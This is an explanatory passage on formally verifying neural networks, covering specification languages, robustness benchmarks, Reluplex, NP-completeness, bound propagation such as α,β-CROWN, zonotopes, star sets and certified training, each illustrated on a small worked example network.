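Cordeiro, Daggitt and others argue in *Neural Network Verification Is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that much of what holds the field back is its languages and tools. As Daggitt and colleagues summarise the argument, specification languages lack rigorous definitions, verifiers produce too few proofs that others can check, the verified network differs from the program that runs, and developers have too little support for training a network to have a given property. VNN-LIB 2.0 addresses the lack of rigorous definitions. Another problem, which they call the embedding gap, is the difference between a requirement about the world and a condition on a network's inputs and outputs.

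Their simulated car in a crosswind shows how this gap arises even when the requirement is precise. Let s and p be the current and previous sensor readings in metres, and c the change in sideways velocity that the network chooses. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller must satisfy

−1.25 < c + 2s − p < 1.25.

In terms of the scaled readings that the network receives, s′ = (s + 4)/8 and p′ = (p + 4)/8, the expression 2s − p becomes 16s′ − 8p′ − 4. A counterexample then has to satisfy either

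16s′ − 8p′ + c ≤ 2.75 or 16s′ − 8p′ + c ≥ 5.25.

An engineer who knows the car can check the first formula, but hardly anyone could tell that the other two describe a road, or notice if 5.25 should have been 5.75. For a network with thousands of inputs, writing such conditions by hand is impractical.

Daggitt and his co-workers split the whole proof into three claims: (1) any controller that obeys the rule in metres keeps the car on the road; (2) any network that satisfies the condition on scaled numbers obeys the rule in metres once the scaling is included; and (3) the trained network satisfies the condition on scaled numbers. Proof assistants such as Agda are good at proving the first claim, and verifiers are good at proving the third, but neither is suited to proving the second, which links them.

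Their language, Vehicle, generates the scaled conditions from a specification in metres. It also converts any counterexample back into metres, so that an engineer can see which sensor readings violate the property. From the same specification, it generates a penalty for use in training and a statement for use in Agda. Without such a tool, developers usually write the property separately for each purpose and hope that the versions agree. The team has proved that the training penalty and the verifier queries match the specification, but not that the export to Agda is correct. Training with the penalty makes the property more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, so the trained network still has to be verified.

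Vehicle can't prove more than the verifier it uses. It rejects properties that mix "for every" with "there exists", such as a requirement that every situation has some safe action. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) also lists probabilistic requirements among the open problems, along with the nonlinear laws of physics from which many safety requirements derive.

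### When the requirement has no formula

A better specification language doesn't help express the requirement that a driving system never miss a pedestrian, because "contains a pedestrian", like "picture of a cat", has no formula over pixel values. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle doesn't easily apply to vision or natural language.

Local robustness usually stands in for the missing requirement. One competition benchmark requires that, under any slight change to a given image, at least one of a small object detector's boxes still finds the same object with enough confidence. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images, and no tool found a counterexample. For a photograph of a pedestrian, such a proof would rule out a miss caused by faint noise. It wouldn't cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that changes many pixels by a lot. It also wouldn't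 cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses in the original photograph.

Training a network to withstand larger changes to its input can make it less accurate on unchanged images. Ladner and colleagues report on two networks with the same design, both trained to be robust on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The one trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.54 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier could also prove robustness for 66.04 percent. For the one trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.19 and 35.49 percent. A requirement that covered only robustness would not account for the lower accuracy on unchanged images.

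Some benchmarks try to describe real changes to the input. MetaRoom covers movements of a camera in a room, but only tiny ones, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark puts an image generator in front of the network under test. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a car at that distance. The property requires the network's estimate of the distance from this picture to be close to the chosen value. This is much nearer to a real requirement than a limit on pixel noise, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If these differ from what a camera records, the property still doesn't match the real requirement.

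### A box around a sentence

Text is harder still, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 5 percent. The safeNLP benchmark therefore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent sentences. One of its two small classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries, where a chatbot's bad advice could do harm.

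For each sentence of the class that the classifier must recognise, the designers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They computed an embedding of 30 numbers for each variant and took the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings. The property requires the classifier to assign every point in the box to that class. According to Ladner and colleagues, the property held for 418 of 1,080 boxes in 2026 and failed for the other 662.

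A proof for one of the 418 boxes shows that the network gives the right answer for every sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, including sentences that aren't among the generated variants. It doesn't cover all paraphrases, because a user may phrase the question in a way that puts its embedding outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings.

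The 662 failures show that the classifiers misclassify at least one point in each of these boxes, which is weaker than showing that 662 questions have a paraphrase they misclassify. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, more than a billion, so most of it may be far from the few embeddings that define it.

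### Signs of a wrong property

An error in the property can lead to a proof as well as a counterexample. Suppose someone swaps two bounds in the query for property A, so that x1 must be at least 1 and at most −1. No input meets both conditions, so the query is unsatisfiable and the verifier reports a proof. It would also report a proof for "y is at most −100". The type system of VNN-LIB 2.0 rejects some errors, such as a reference to a third input that doesn't exist, but contradictory bounds are syntactically valid. A simple precaution is to run the query without its output condition. If it is still unsatisfiable, X is empty.

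A property can also be true for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. The example network's output is never negative, but this is true of any sum of ReLUs, whatever their input weights. One test is to change a trained weight and check whether the property still holds. Changing the first output weight to 1.3 makes property A false, so A depends on the trained weights, but "y is at least 0" remains true.

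If the verifier returns a counterexample, someone has to check whether that input could occur in practice. This is often in doubt when the property uses boxes, because they let every input vary independently. MetaRoom's boxes, for example, contain images in which one pixel looks as it would from one camera position and its neighbour as it would from another. The power-grid benchmark's variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws, as its designers acknowledge. In 2026 tools found counterexamples in 6 of its 69 instances, and an engineer would have to check whether a real grid could produce them before concluding that the network is at fault.

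The usual remedy is to shrink X. Property B fails at (1, 0). But if the sensor that supplies x1 can never report more than 0.5, then y is at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on the remaining inputs, and B holds. The proof assumes the limit of 0.5, so the surrounding system has to enforce it.

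## Deciding a property exactly, and how hard that is

A ReLU network with fixed weights has finitely many linear pieces, so a verifier can in principle settle exactly any query made of linear conditions. Exact methods differ mainly in how many of those pieces they must examine.

### One linear program per case

The most direct method goes through the on-off patterns of the neurons one at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input with that pattern satisfies the query. For the four patterns of the example network, the answers are:

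| Active neurons | y | Can y exceed 2.5 (violating A)? | Can y exceed 1.5 (violating B)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2·x1 | no, x1 would have to exceed 1.25 | yes, at (1, 0) |
| first only | x1 + x2 | no, the sum is at most 2 | yes, at (0.9, 1) |
| second only | x1 − x2 | no, the difference is at most 2 | yes, at (0.9, −1) |
| neither | 0 | no | no |

To refute B, the verifier can stop at the first row. To prove A, it has to rule out all four.

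Each linear program can be solved in time polynomial in its size, and commercial solvers handle programs with many thousands of variables. The method is slow because there are 2^n patterns. Katz and colleagues report that the running time of solvers that enumerate them does grow exponentially in practice, so the method is useful only for very small networks.

### Putting the cases into one problem

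Another approach is to give each neuron a switch and let a solver choose the settings. Take the first hidden neuron of the example network. Its input a lies between −2 and 2 on the square, and its output is h = ReLU(a). Let d be a variable that can only be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0

h ≥ a

h ≤ a + 2(1 − d)

h ≤ 2d.

If d is 1, the third line becomes h ≤ a. Together with the second line, this gives h = a, and the first line then implies that a is at least zero, so the neuron is active. If d is 0, the last line becomes h ≤ 0, so h is zero by the first line, and a is at most zero by the second. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. They are all linear, but d must be a whole number, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The example network needs two switches, one for each hidden neuron, and the query for property A adds the bounds of the square and the condition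 on y.

The constant 2 in the last two inequalities comes from the range of a, and a mistake there can make the verifier unsound. If 0.7 were used for both neurons, neither output could exceed 0.7, so y could not exceed 1.4, and the solver would wrongly report that property B holds. The encoding would have excluded every counterexample, along with many legitimate inputs.

A constant that is too large leaves the encoding correct but slows the solver down. Solvers usually begin by letting d take fractional values, which gives a quick but loose estimate, and then fix d to 0 or 1 where the estimate is not good enough. With fractional values of d, an input of a = 0 permits an output of up to 1 when the constant is 2, and up to 50 when the constant is 100. Much of the work in using this encoding well is therefore finding tight ranges for the neurons.

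Sometimes no suitable constant exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the ranges are guaranteed to exist only if the property bounds every input. If x1 could be any real number, then so could a, and no finite constant would be large enough. Case-by-case linear programs do not have this problem.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. It settled three within about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Judging by its logs, it succeeded only when it did not have to split into cases. But the encoding is still used, and according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN applies it to smaller networks after computing tight ranges by other means.

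### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays choosing between cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly.

The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable. Some variables are free to move, and the equations determine the rest. If a variable is outside its permitted range, the method moves it back and recalculates the variables that depend on it. This may push another variable out of range, which the method must then fix too. To move a variable that currently depends on others, the method first rewrites the equations so that this variable swaps roles with a free one, which is called a pivot. If a variable is out of range and none of the variables it depends on can move in a way that brings it back, the problem has no solution.

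Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and initially treats them as unrelated. All the equations hold at every step, but a ReLU may be temporarily broken, meaning that its output variable differs from the ReLU of its input variable. The algorithm repairs broken ReLUs one at a time by changing either variable.

Consider the search for a violation of property B. To leave no doubt about strict inequalities, let the query ask for y of at least 1.6, and write h1 and h2 for the outputs of the two hidden neurons. The equations are a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2 and y = h1 + h2. Starting with every variable at zero, one possible run is:

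| Step | x1 | x2 | a | h1 | b | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to 1.6 by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising a | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Bring x1 back to 1 by raising x2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Repair the second ReLU by raising h2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

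In the last row, every variable is in range and both ReLUs are correct, so (1, 0.6) is a counterexample to B. The algorithm found it without deciding in advance which neurons were active.

Repairs alone cannot prove property A. No assignment satisfies the query "y is at least 2.5", so they could continue forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits into two cases once the count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at five after some experimenting. Suppose it splits on the first neuron:

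- If the first neuron is inactive, h1 is zero and h2 has to be at least 2.5. But b is at most 2, so this case is impossible whatever the second neuron does.
- If the first neuron is active, the query still has to be split on the second neuron, and both of the resulting cases are impossible.

The proof takes three final cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but on larger networks one early contradiction can rule out an enormous number of patterns at once. A split also narrows the ranges of other variables, which can settle more neurons without splitting on them. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs fixed all the others. Thirty splits can still produce about a billion cases, but that is far fewer than the 2^300 patterns possible with 300 ReLUs.

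When a case fails, Reluplex also identifies which splits caused the contradiction. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and reaches a contradiction that follows from the fifth. The other branches of the sixth, seventh and eighth would lead to the same contradiction, so Reluplex undoes all three immediately without trying them. The technique comes from solvers for Boolean logic, where it is standard.

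Gurobi failed on most of the eight queries, while Reluplex solved each in 2 to 93 seconds. Four general-purpose logic solvers did worse than Gurobi. Two of them solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating-point arithmetic.

Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete. The completeness proof relies on the simple method of splitting on every ReLU, which leaves a finite set of linear programs. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic. The implementation used floating-point numbers for speed and made corrections when the accumulated rounding error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

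### A Boolean formula inside a network

Even a cleverer algorithm would probably have to check exponentially many cases for some networks, because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

The standard puzzle is 3-SAT. It starts from a formula made of clauses, each of which contains three variables or their negations joined by "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses together. Take the formula

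(u or v or w) and (not u or not v or w).

Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not u" becomes 1 − u. A clause holds if its three terms add up to at least 1. For the first clause, ReLU(1 − u − v − w) is therefore 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. For the second clause the corresponding neuron is ReLU(u + v − w − 1). Now let the network's first output be

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v − w) − ReLU(u + v − w − 1).

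Each failed clause lowers y1 by 1, so y1 is at least 1 exactly when every clause holds. With u true and the others false, y1 is 1. With u and v true and w false, the second clause fails and y1 is 0.

This argument assumes that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, whereas a network accepts everything in between. Fractions can cheat. For example, the formula "(u or u or u) and (not u or not u or not u)" is plainly contradictory, but at u = 0.5 the terms of both clauses add up to 1.5, so both would count as satisfied. The network needs a second output that detects fractions. The expression ReLU(u) − 2 ReLU(u − 0.5) is zero at u = 0 and at u = 1 and positive everywhere between them. Let y2 be the sum of these expressions over all variables. Then the query

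every input lies between 0 and 1, y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0

has a solution exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so it is quick to build. If somebody had a fast algorithm for every verification query, they would also have a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

This makes the query problem NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe none exists.

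Katz and colleagues gave a similar proof in 2017, with a different method for excluding fractions. Their method computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, which is allowed, so the method doesn't exclude fractions as intended. Requiring the result to be at least ε/2 fixes this, because x must then be close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange, who pointed out flaws in the proof, note that an extended version of the paper fixed this part, and they also give their own repair.

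### Short counterexamples, long proofs

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. Verification belongs to NP if a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits, since anyone can then check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange observe that the 2017 proof did not show this, and that it needs showing because the inputs are real numbers.

They close the gap with a different certificate, the list of which neurons are active. Given that list, checking the query requires solving one linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the size of the program, so if a counterexample exists, a short one does too. The same proof works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces.

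The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is a short certificate that the property fails, but no comparable certificate is known in general for a property that holds. If every true property of every ReLU network had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and most theorists doubt this too. So even a perfect verifier would probably have to produce some extremely long proofs.

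Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard if all weights and biases come from just three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem takes only polynomial time, because the number of patterns to try is also limited. The difficulty comes from the neurons' switches, so a network of purely linear neurons would be easy to verify at any size.

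Verifying a network with fixed weights is probably easier than training one, but these results show that it is still hard. Training is ∃ℝ-complete, while verification is NP-complete, and NP lies inside ∃ℝ and is probably smaller.

### Testing verifiers with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this kind of encoding to build SAT ReLU, a benchmark for verifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, it consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, and the query requires y1 to be at least 1 and y2 to be at most 0. The networks can have up to 700 hidden neurons, 500 for the clauses and 200 for excluding fractional values.

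The 50 satisfiable formulas, like the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, show when a verifier falsely claims a proof. The other 50 are unsatisfiable and test whether a verifier can find a proof, which is the only way to settle them.

The benchmark tests correctness more than speed. Modern solvers for Boolean formulas usually handle random formulas with 100 variables quickly, even though there are about 10^30 combinations of true and false. Random 3-SAT tends to be hardest at a little over four clauses per variable, and many formulas in the benchmark's range have fewer. The task is harder for a neural network verifier than for a Boolean solver, because the formula is encoded as a set of weights and the inputs are real-valued. Good results on these formulas would therefore show that some encoded formulas are manageable despite the worst-case theorem, but not that a verifier can handle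 the hardest ones.

### Stable neurons

NP-hardness means no known algorithm is fast on every network. Many queries that engineers care about are much easier than the worst case, most often because they cover only a small set of inputs.

If each coordinate of the input (0.5, 0.25) to the example network can change by up to 0.1, a stays between 0.55 and 0.95 and b between 0.05 and 0.45. Both neurons are active throughout this small square, so there is only one case, y = 2·x1, and the largest output is 1.2. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.25, b ranges from −0.25 to 0.75. The second neuron is then unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign, and there are two cases. On the full square, both neurons are unstable and there are four cases.

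In general, only the unstable neurons increase the number of possible patterns. A network with 300 ReLUs, of which 280 are stable, has at most 2^20 patterns, or about a million. The effect appears in robustness tests by Katz and colleagues on one aircraft network, where a proof around one test point took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

A verifier must first bound each neuron's inputs to determine which neurons are stable. Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable and cause unnecessary splits, so most of the work in modern solvers goes into computing bounds quickly.

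The number of unstable neurons is also a feature of how a network is written, and two networks that compute the same function can differ in it. If a neuron is always active, it passes on its input z unchanged. So does

t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)

for any constant t. If t lies inside the range of z, this formula replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones and leaves the network's outputs exactly as they were. A tool called ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, uses the general idea to create harder tests for the competition. It takes an existing network and property and destabilises stable neurons systematically, which produces an equivalent network that is harder to verify. The property is exactly as true as before, so the extra difficulty comes only from the way the network represents the function.

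### Few inputs, fewer pieces

A small number of inputs also limits the number of cases, even when every neuron is unstable. In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between inactive and active along a straight line. Two lines divide the plane into at most four regions, which matches the four on-off patterns of the example network. Three lines make at most seven regions, but three neurons have eight on-off patterns, so at least one pattern never occurs. This gap grows quickly as neurons are added to the layer.

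For n neurons in one layer and k inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With 300 neurons and 5 inputs this comes to about 2 × 10^10, against 2^300 on-off patterns. For a fixed number of inputs the count grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Even so, at a thousand linear programs per second, 2 × 10^10 of them would take about 230 days.

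Depth weakens this limit. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers, or 50 per layer if they are evenly divided. The first layer then cuts the input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, and each later layer can cut every existing piece into up to that many. The upper limit is therefore about 2 × 10^38 pieces, which is far below 2^300 but still too many to check one by one. A trained network may have many fewer.

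The limit disappears when a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, because every on-off pattern can then occur. A greyscale image of 784 pixels has more inputs than a layer of 300 neurons needs, so the formula gives 2^300 again. For image classifiers, exact verification has to rely on small input sets and good bounds.

How often a verifier can decide a property within a time limit depends on the network. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. The trial covered 10,000 robustness properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, about 5 percent, ran out of time. For the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of up to 2/255, the share was 6.6 percent for the standard version and 14.3 percent for a wider one. For changes of up to 8/255, it was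 about 1.3 percent for both versions, so neither network size nor the size of the permitted change predicts the difficulty by itself.

Each of those 2,994 properties is either true or false, and a complete method running in exact arithmetic would eventually establish which. Fixed weights make the question decidable but do not guarantee a quick answer, and a proof that would take a century is no more useful to an engineer with a deadline than an undecided result.

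## Bounding the outputs and splitting into cases

The leading verifiers use bounds to avoid checking most on-off patterns. They first search for a counterexample, because finding one disproves the property. If the search fails, they quickly compute bounds on the output. If those bounds are too loose to prove the property, they split the problem into cases and bound each one, a procedure called branch and bound.

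### Searching first

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in X, moves the input in the direction that brings the output towards a violation fastest, puts it back into X if it has left, and repeats. For example, property B is the false claim that y is at most 1.5. If the search starts at (0.2, 0.4), y is 0.6 and only the first neuron is active, so y grows equally fast with x1 and x2. Adding 0.5 to both gives (0.7, 0.9), where y is 1.6, so one step refutes B.

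The search can also get stuck. At (−0.5, 0.2) both neurons are inactive, so small changes to the input leave y at 0 and the gradient gives no direction. The same is true across a quarter of the square. From anywhere else, small enough steps eventually reach a violation, so ten searches from random starting points would all fail only about once in a million attempts. Ten random samples without gradient steps would find no violation in 22 percent of attempts. Larger networks have more places to get stuck, so verifiers often restart the search many times.

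SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, shows how far a tool can get without splitting into cases. It runs PGD, then computes bounds, and gives up if they don't prove the property. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, against 1,982. Splitting into cases seems to matter mostly for proofs, although SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor (GPU), which probably accounts for part of the gap.

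### Two quick bounds for property A

Property A, the claim that y is at most 2.5 on the square, has no counterexample, so a verifier has to prove it. The method that takes the least computation finds an interval for each neuron. Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, both a and b lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4.

This bound is sound but too loose. For y to reach 4, both a and b would have to be 2, but a = 2 requires x2 = 1 and b = 2 requires x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

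Linear bounds keep some of the connection. For z between −2 and 2,

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1.

The right-hand side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, and the ReLU never rises above it. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms have cancelled. The bound is now 3, which is better than 4 but still above 2.5.

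A relaxation replaces the ReLU with a simpler set that contains all its true behaviour. This one is too loose, because at the input (1, 0) it allows each hidden neuron to output 1.5 when the true output is 1. A linear program that used the same ranges and treated each neuron separately wouldn't improve the bound, because these false outputs satisfy all its constraints.

### Three cases prove property A

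The next step is to split on the sign of a. The first case, where a is at most 0, holds because the first neuron outputs 0, so y equals ReLU(b), which is at most 2.

If a is at least 0, the first neuron outputs a itself and only the second needs the relaxation:

y ≤ a + b/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

That bound is still too high, so the verifier also splits on the sign of b. When b ≥ 0, y = a + b = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When b ≤ 0, y = a = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2.

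| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | 3 | split on a |
| a ≤ 0 | 2 | closed |
| a ≥ 0 | 3 | split on b |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 2 | closed |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 2 | closed |

The three closed cases cover the whole square, so property A is true.

Reluplex also needed three final cases for this property, but the two methods differ in the amount of computation per case. Reluplex works through a linear program one step at a time, while bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for many cases at once. Bound propagation with splitting can be complete for ReLU networks, because a linear program can settle any case that remains open after the verifier has split on every unstable neuron.

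A verifier can instead split the inputs, for example by cutting the square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5. In the part where x1 is between 0.5 and 1, a and b each lie between −0.5 and 2. The line above the ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4, so y is at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The bounds for the other two parts are about 1.33 and 1.8, so this is another proof of A with three cases.

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. This is because halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 parts, while halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image produces 2^784. Input splitting can also continue forever when a property holds with no margin. The claim "y is at most 2" is true, but any small box around the corner (1, 1) contains points where b is positive and points where it is negative, so the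 relaxed bound there stays slightly above 2. Splitting on the neurons does prove the claim.

### Working backward from the output

The calculation that led to x1 + 2 extends to networks of any depth. The method, called CROWN, starts at the output and works back to the inputs:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU by a line. For an upper bound on the output, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets a line above the ReLU, and one with a negative coefficient gets a line below it.
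3. Substitute the layer's weights and biases, so that the expression depends on the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no approximation. To find l and u for a neuron deep in the network, the verifier runs the same procedure starting from that neuron.

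Working backward lets terms cancel before the verifier takes any maximum, as the x2 terms did above. Interval arithmetic takes a maximum at every neuron, before such terms can cancel.

The free slope α leaves room for improvement. Consider the claim that y is never less than x1, which is true because y − x1 is the larger of |x1| and |x2|. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two neurons, the lower bound is

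y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2.

If each slope is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can fall to −1 somewhere on the square for every combination of slopes. With both slopes at 0.5, it is exactly 0, which proves the claim. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the optimisation stops early, though it may be looser.

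The β in α,β-CROWN deals with a problem that arises after a split, when the bound for a case leaves out the conditions that define that case. Suppose the verifier had tried to prove the same claim by splitting on both neurons. When both are active, y − x1 equals x1, which can't be negative because it is half of a + b, and both a and b are at least 0. But the final step of the procedure takes the minimum over the whole square and returns −1. Another split wouldn't help, because no unstable neuron is left.

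β-CROWN puts these conditions back with multipliers. Because a and b are at least 0 in this case,

x1 ≥ x1 − β1·a − β2·b

for any β1 and β2 that are not negative. With both at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the case closes. The tool can optimise the multipliers together with the slopes, so it gets much of the benefit of a linear program without running one.

### Cutting away what the relaxation allows

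Cutting planes are extra inequalities that every true behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation may violate. In the example network, the two hidden outputs always add up to at most x1 + 1. Adding this inequality removes the false outputs at (1, 0) and gives y ≤ 2 without a split. It works because it constrains the two neurons jointly, but a person or an algorithm has to find it first.

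α,β-CROWN can use cuts during bound propagation, and one of its components, BICCOS, infers them from branch and bound. Suppose that a verifier has closed the case where two particular neurons of a large network are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, and the verifier can use this fact in all the other branches. NeuralSAT, the verifier that came fourth in 2026, uses a related technique from logic solvers, in which each failed combination of cases becomes a rule for the rest of the search.

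A newer addition to α,β-CROWN, called Clip-and-Verify, shrinks the region by removing parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample, then tightens the bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's description of the method. For Property A, the first linear bound was x1 + 2, so any counterexample must have x1 above 0.5. On the remaining quarter of the square, the bound is 2.4, as in the input split above, which proves Property A without splitting. The team says the method can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural networks that serve as Lyapunov functions.

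### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools move a whole set of values forward through the network. A common choice is the zonotope, a shape given by a centre and a list of directions called generators. Each point of the zonotope is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes verification with zonotopes in three steps: represent the inputs as a zonotope, enclose the output of each layer in turn, and check the final zonotope against the property. Weighted sums map one zonotope exactly onto another, but nonlinear activations need an approximation.

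For the example network, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where each e is free to take any value from −1 to 1. Then a = e1 + e2 and b = e1 − e2. On the range from −2 to 2, a ReLU lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the tool replaces it by z/2 + 1/2 + e/2 with a new e for each neuron. The output becomes

y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper end is the same as with linear bounds. The lower end is worse than the 0 that intervals give, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre and fits the one-sided output of a ReLU badly.

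The formula still contains e1, so it shows that y rises and falls with x1. Subtracting x1 leaves 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which is never negative, so one forward pass proves that y is at least x1. PyRAT's developers say that such relations between inputs and networks helped them support the more complex properties in VNN-LIB 2.0. One pass also covers all the outputs, whereas the backward method has to start again for each quantity it bounds.

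Albarghouthi traces the zonotope method to Antoine Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and dates its use for neural networks to 2018. Every unstable neuron adds a generator, which slows the analysis. Tools therefore remove some generators, which loses some precision.

A star set also consists of a centre and directions, but arbitrary linear constraints can limit the multiples of those directions. An analysis can therefore compute a ReLU's output exactly by splitting the star into one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. An exact analysis of the example network ends with four stars, one for each triangle of the square.

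Because the sets are exact, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can return all the inputs that violate a property. For property B, these inputs fill the region with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −1), (0.75, −0.75) and (0.75, 0.75), except for the edge where y is exactly 1.5. An engineer can see from this region, but not from the single counterexample (1, 0), that the violations come from large values of x1. Exact analysis can be slow because finding the range of a star requires linear programs, and the number of stars can double with each unstable neuron. NNV therefore starts with sampling, then tries approximate sets, and uses exact analysis last.

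Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026, like those of 2025, combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. This favours the backward method for single properties of large networks, but the contest doesn't compare methods cleanly, because scores also depend on how each tool is programmed and which kinds of layer it supports. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also combined several methods: bound propagation, zonotopes and star sets.

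### Training a network that is easier to verify

Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify once its weights are fixed. Certified training computes a bound on the network's worst behaviour around each training example and adds it to the training loss. It often uses interval bounds because they are quick enough to recompute at every training step.

The example network shows how this can help and why it can reduce accuracy. Suppose that y must not exceed 1.5 when each coordinate of the input (0.5, 0.25) changes by up to 0.25. The requirement holds, but a can reach 1.25 and b can reach 0.75, so interval arithmetic only shows that y is at most 2. Training could reduce this bound to 1.5 by multiplying both output weights by 0.75, and interval arithmetic would then prove the requirement. But the output at (0.5, 0.25) would also drop from 1 to 0.75, which is an error if 1 was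 the right answer.

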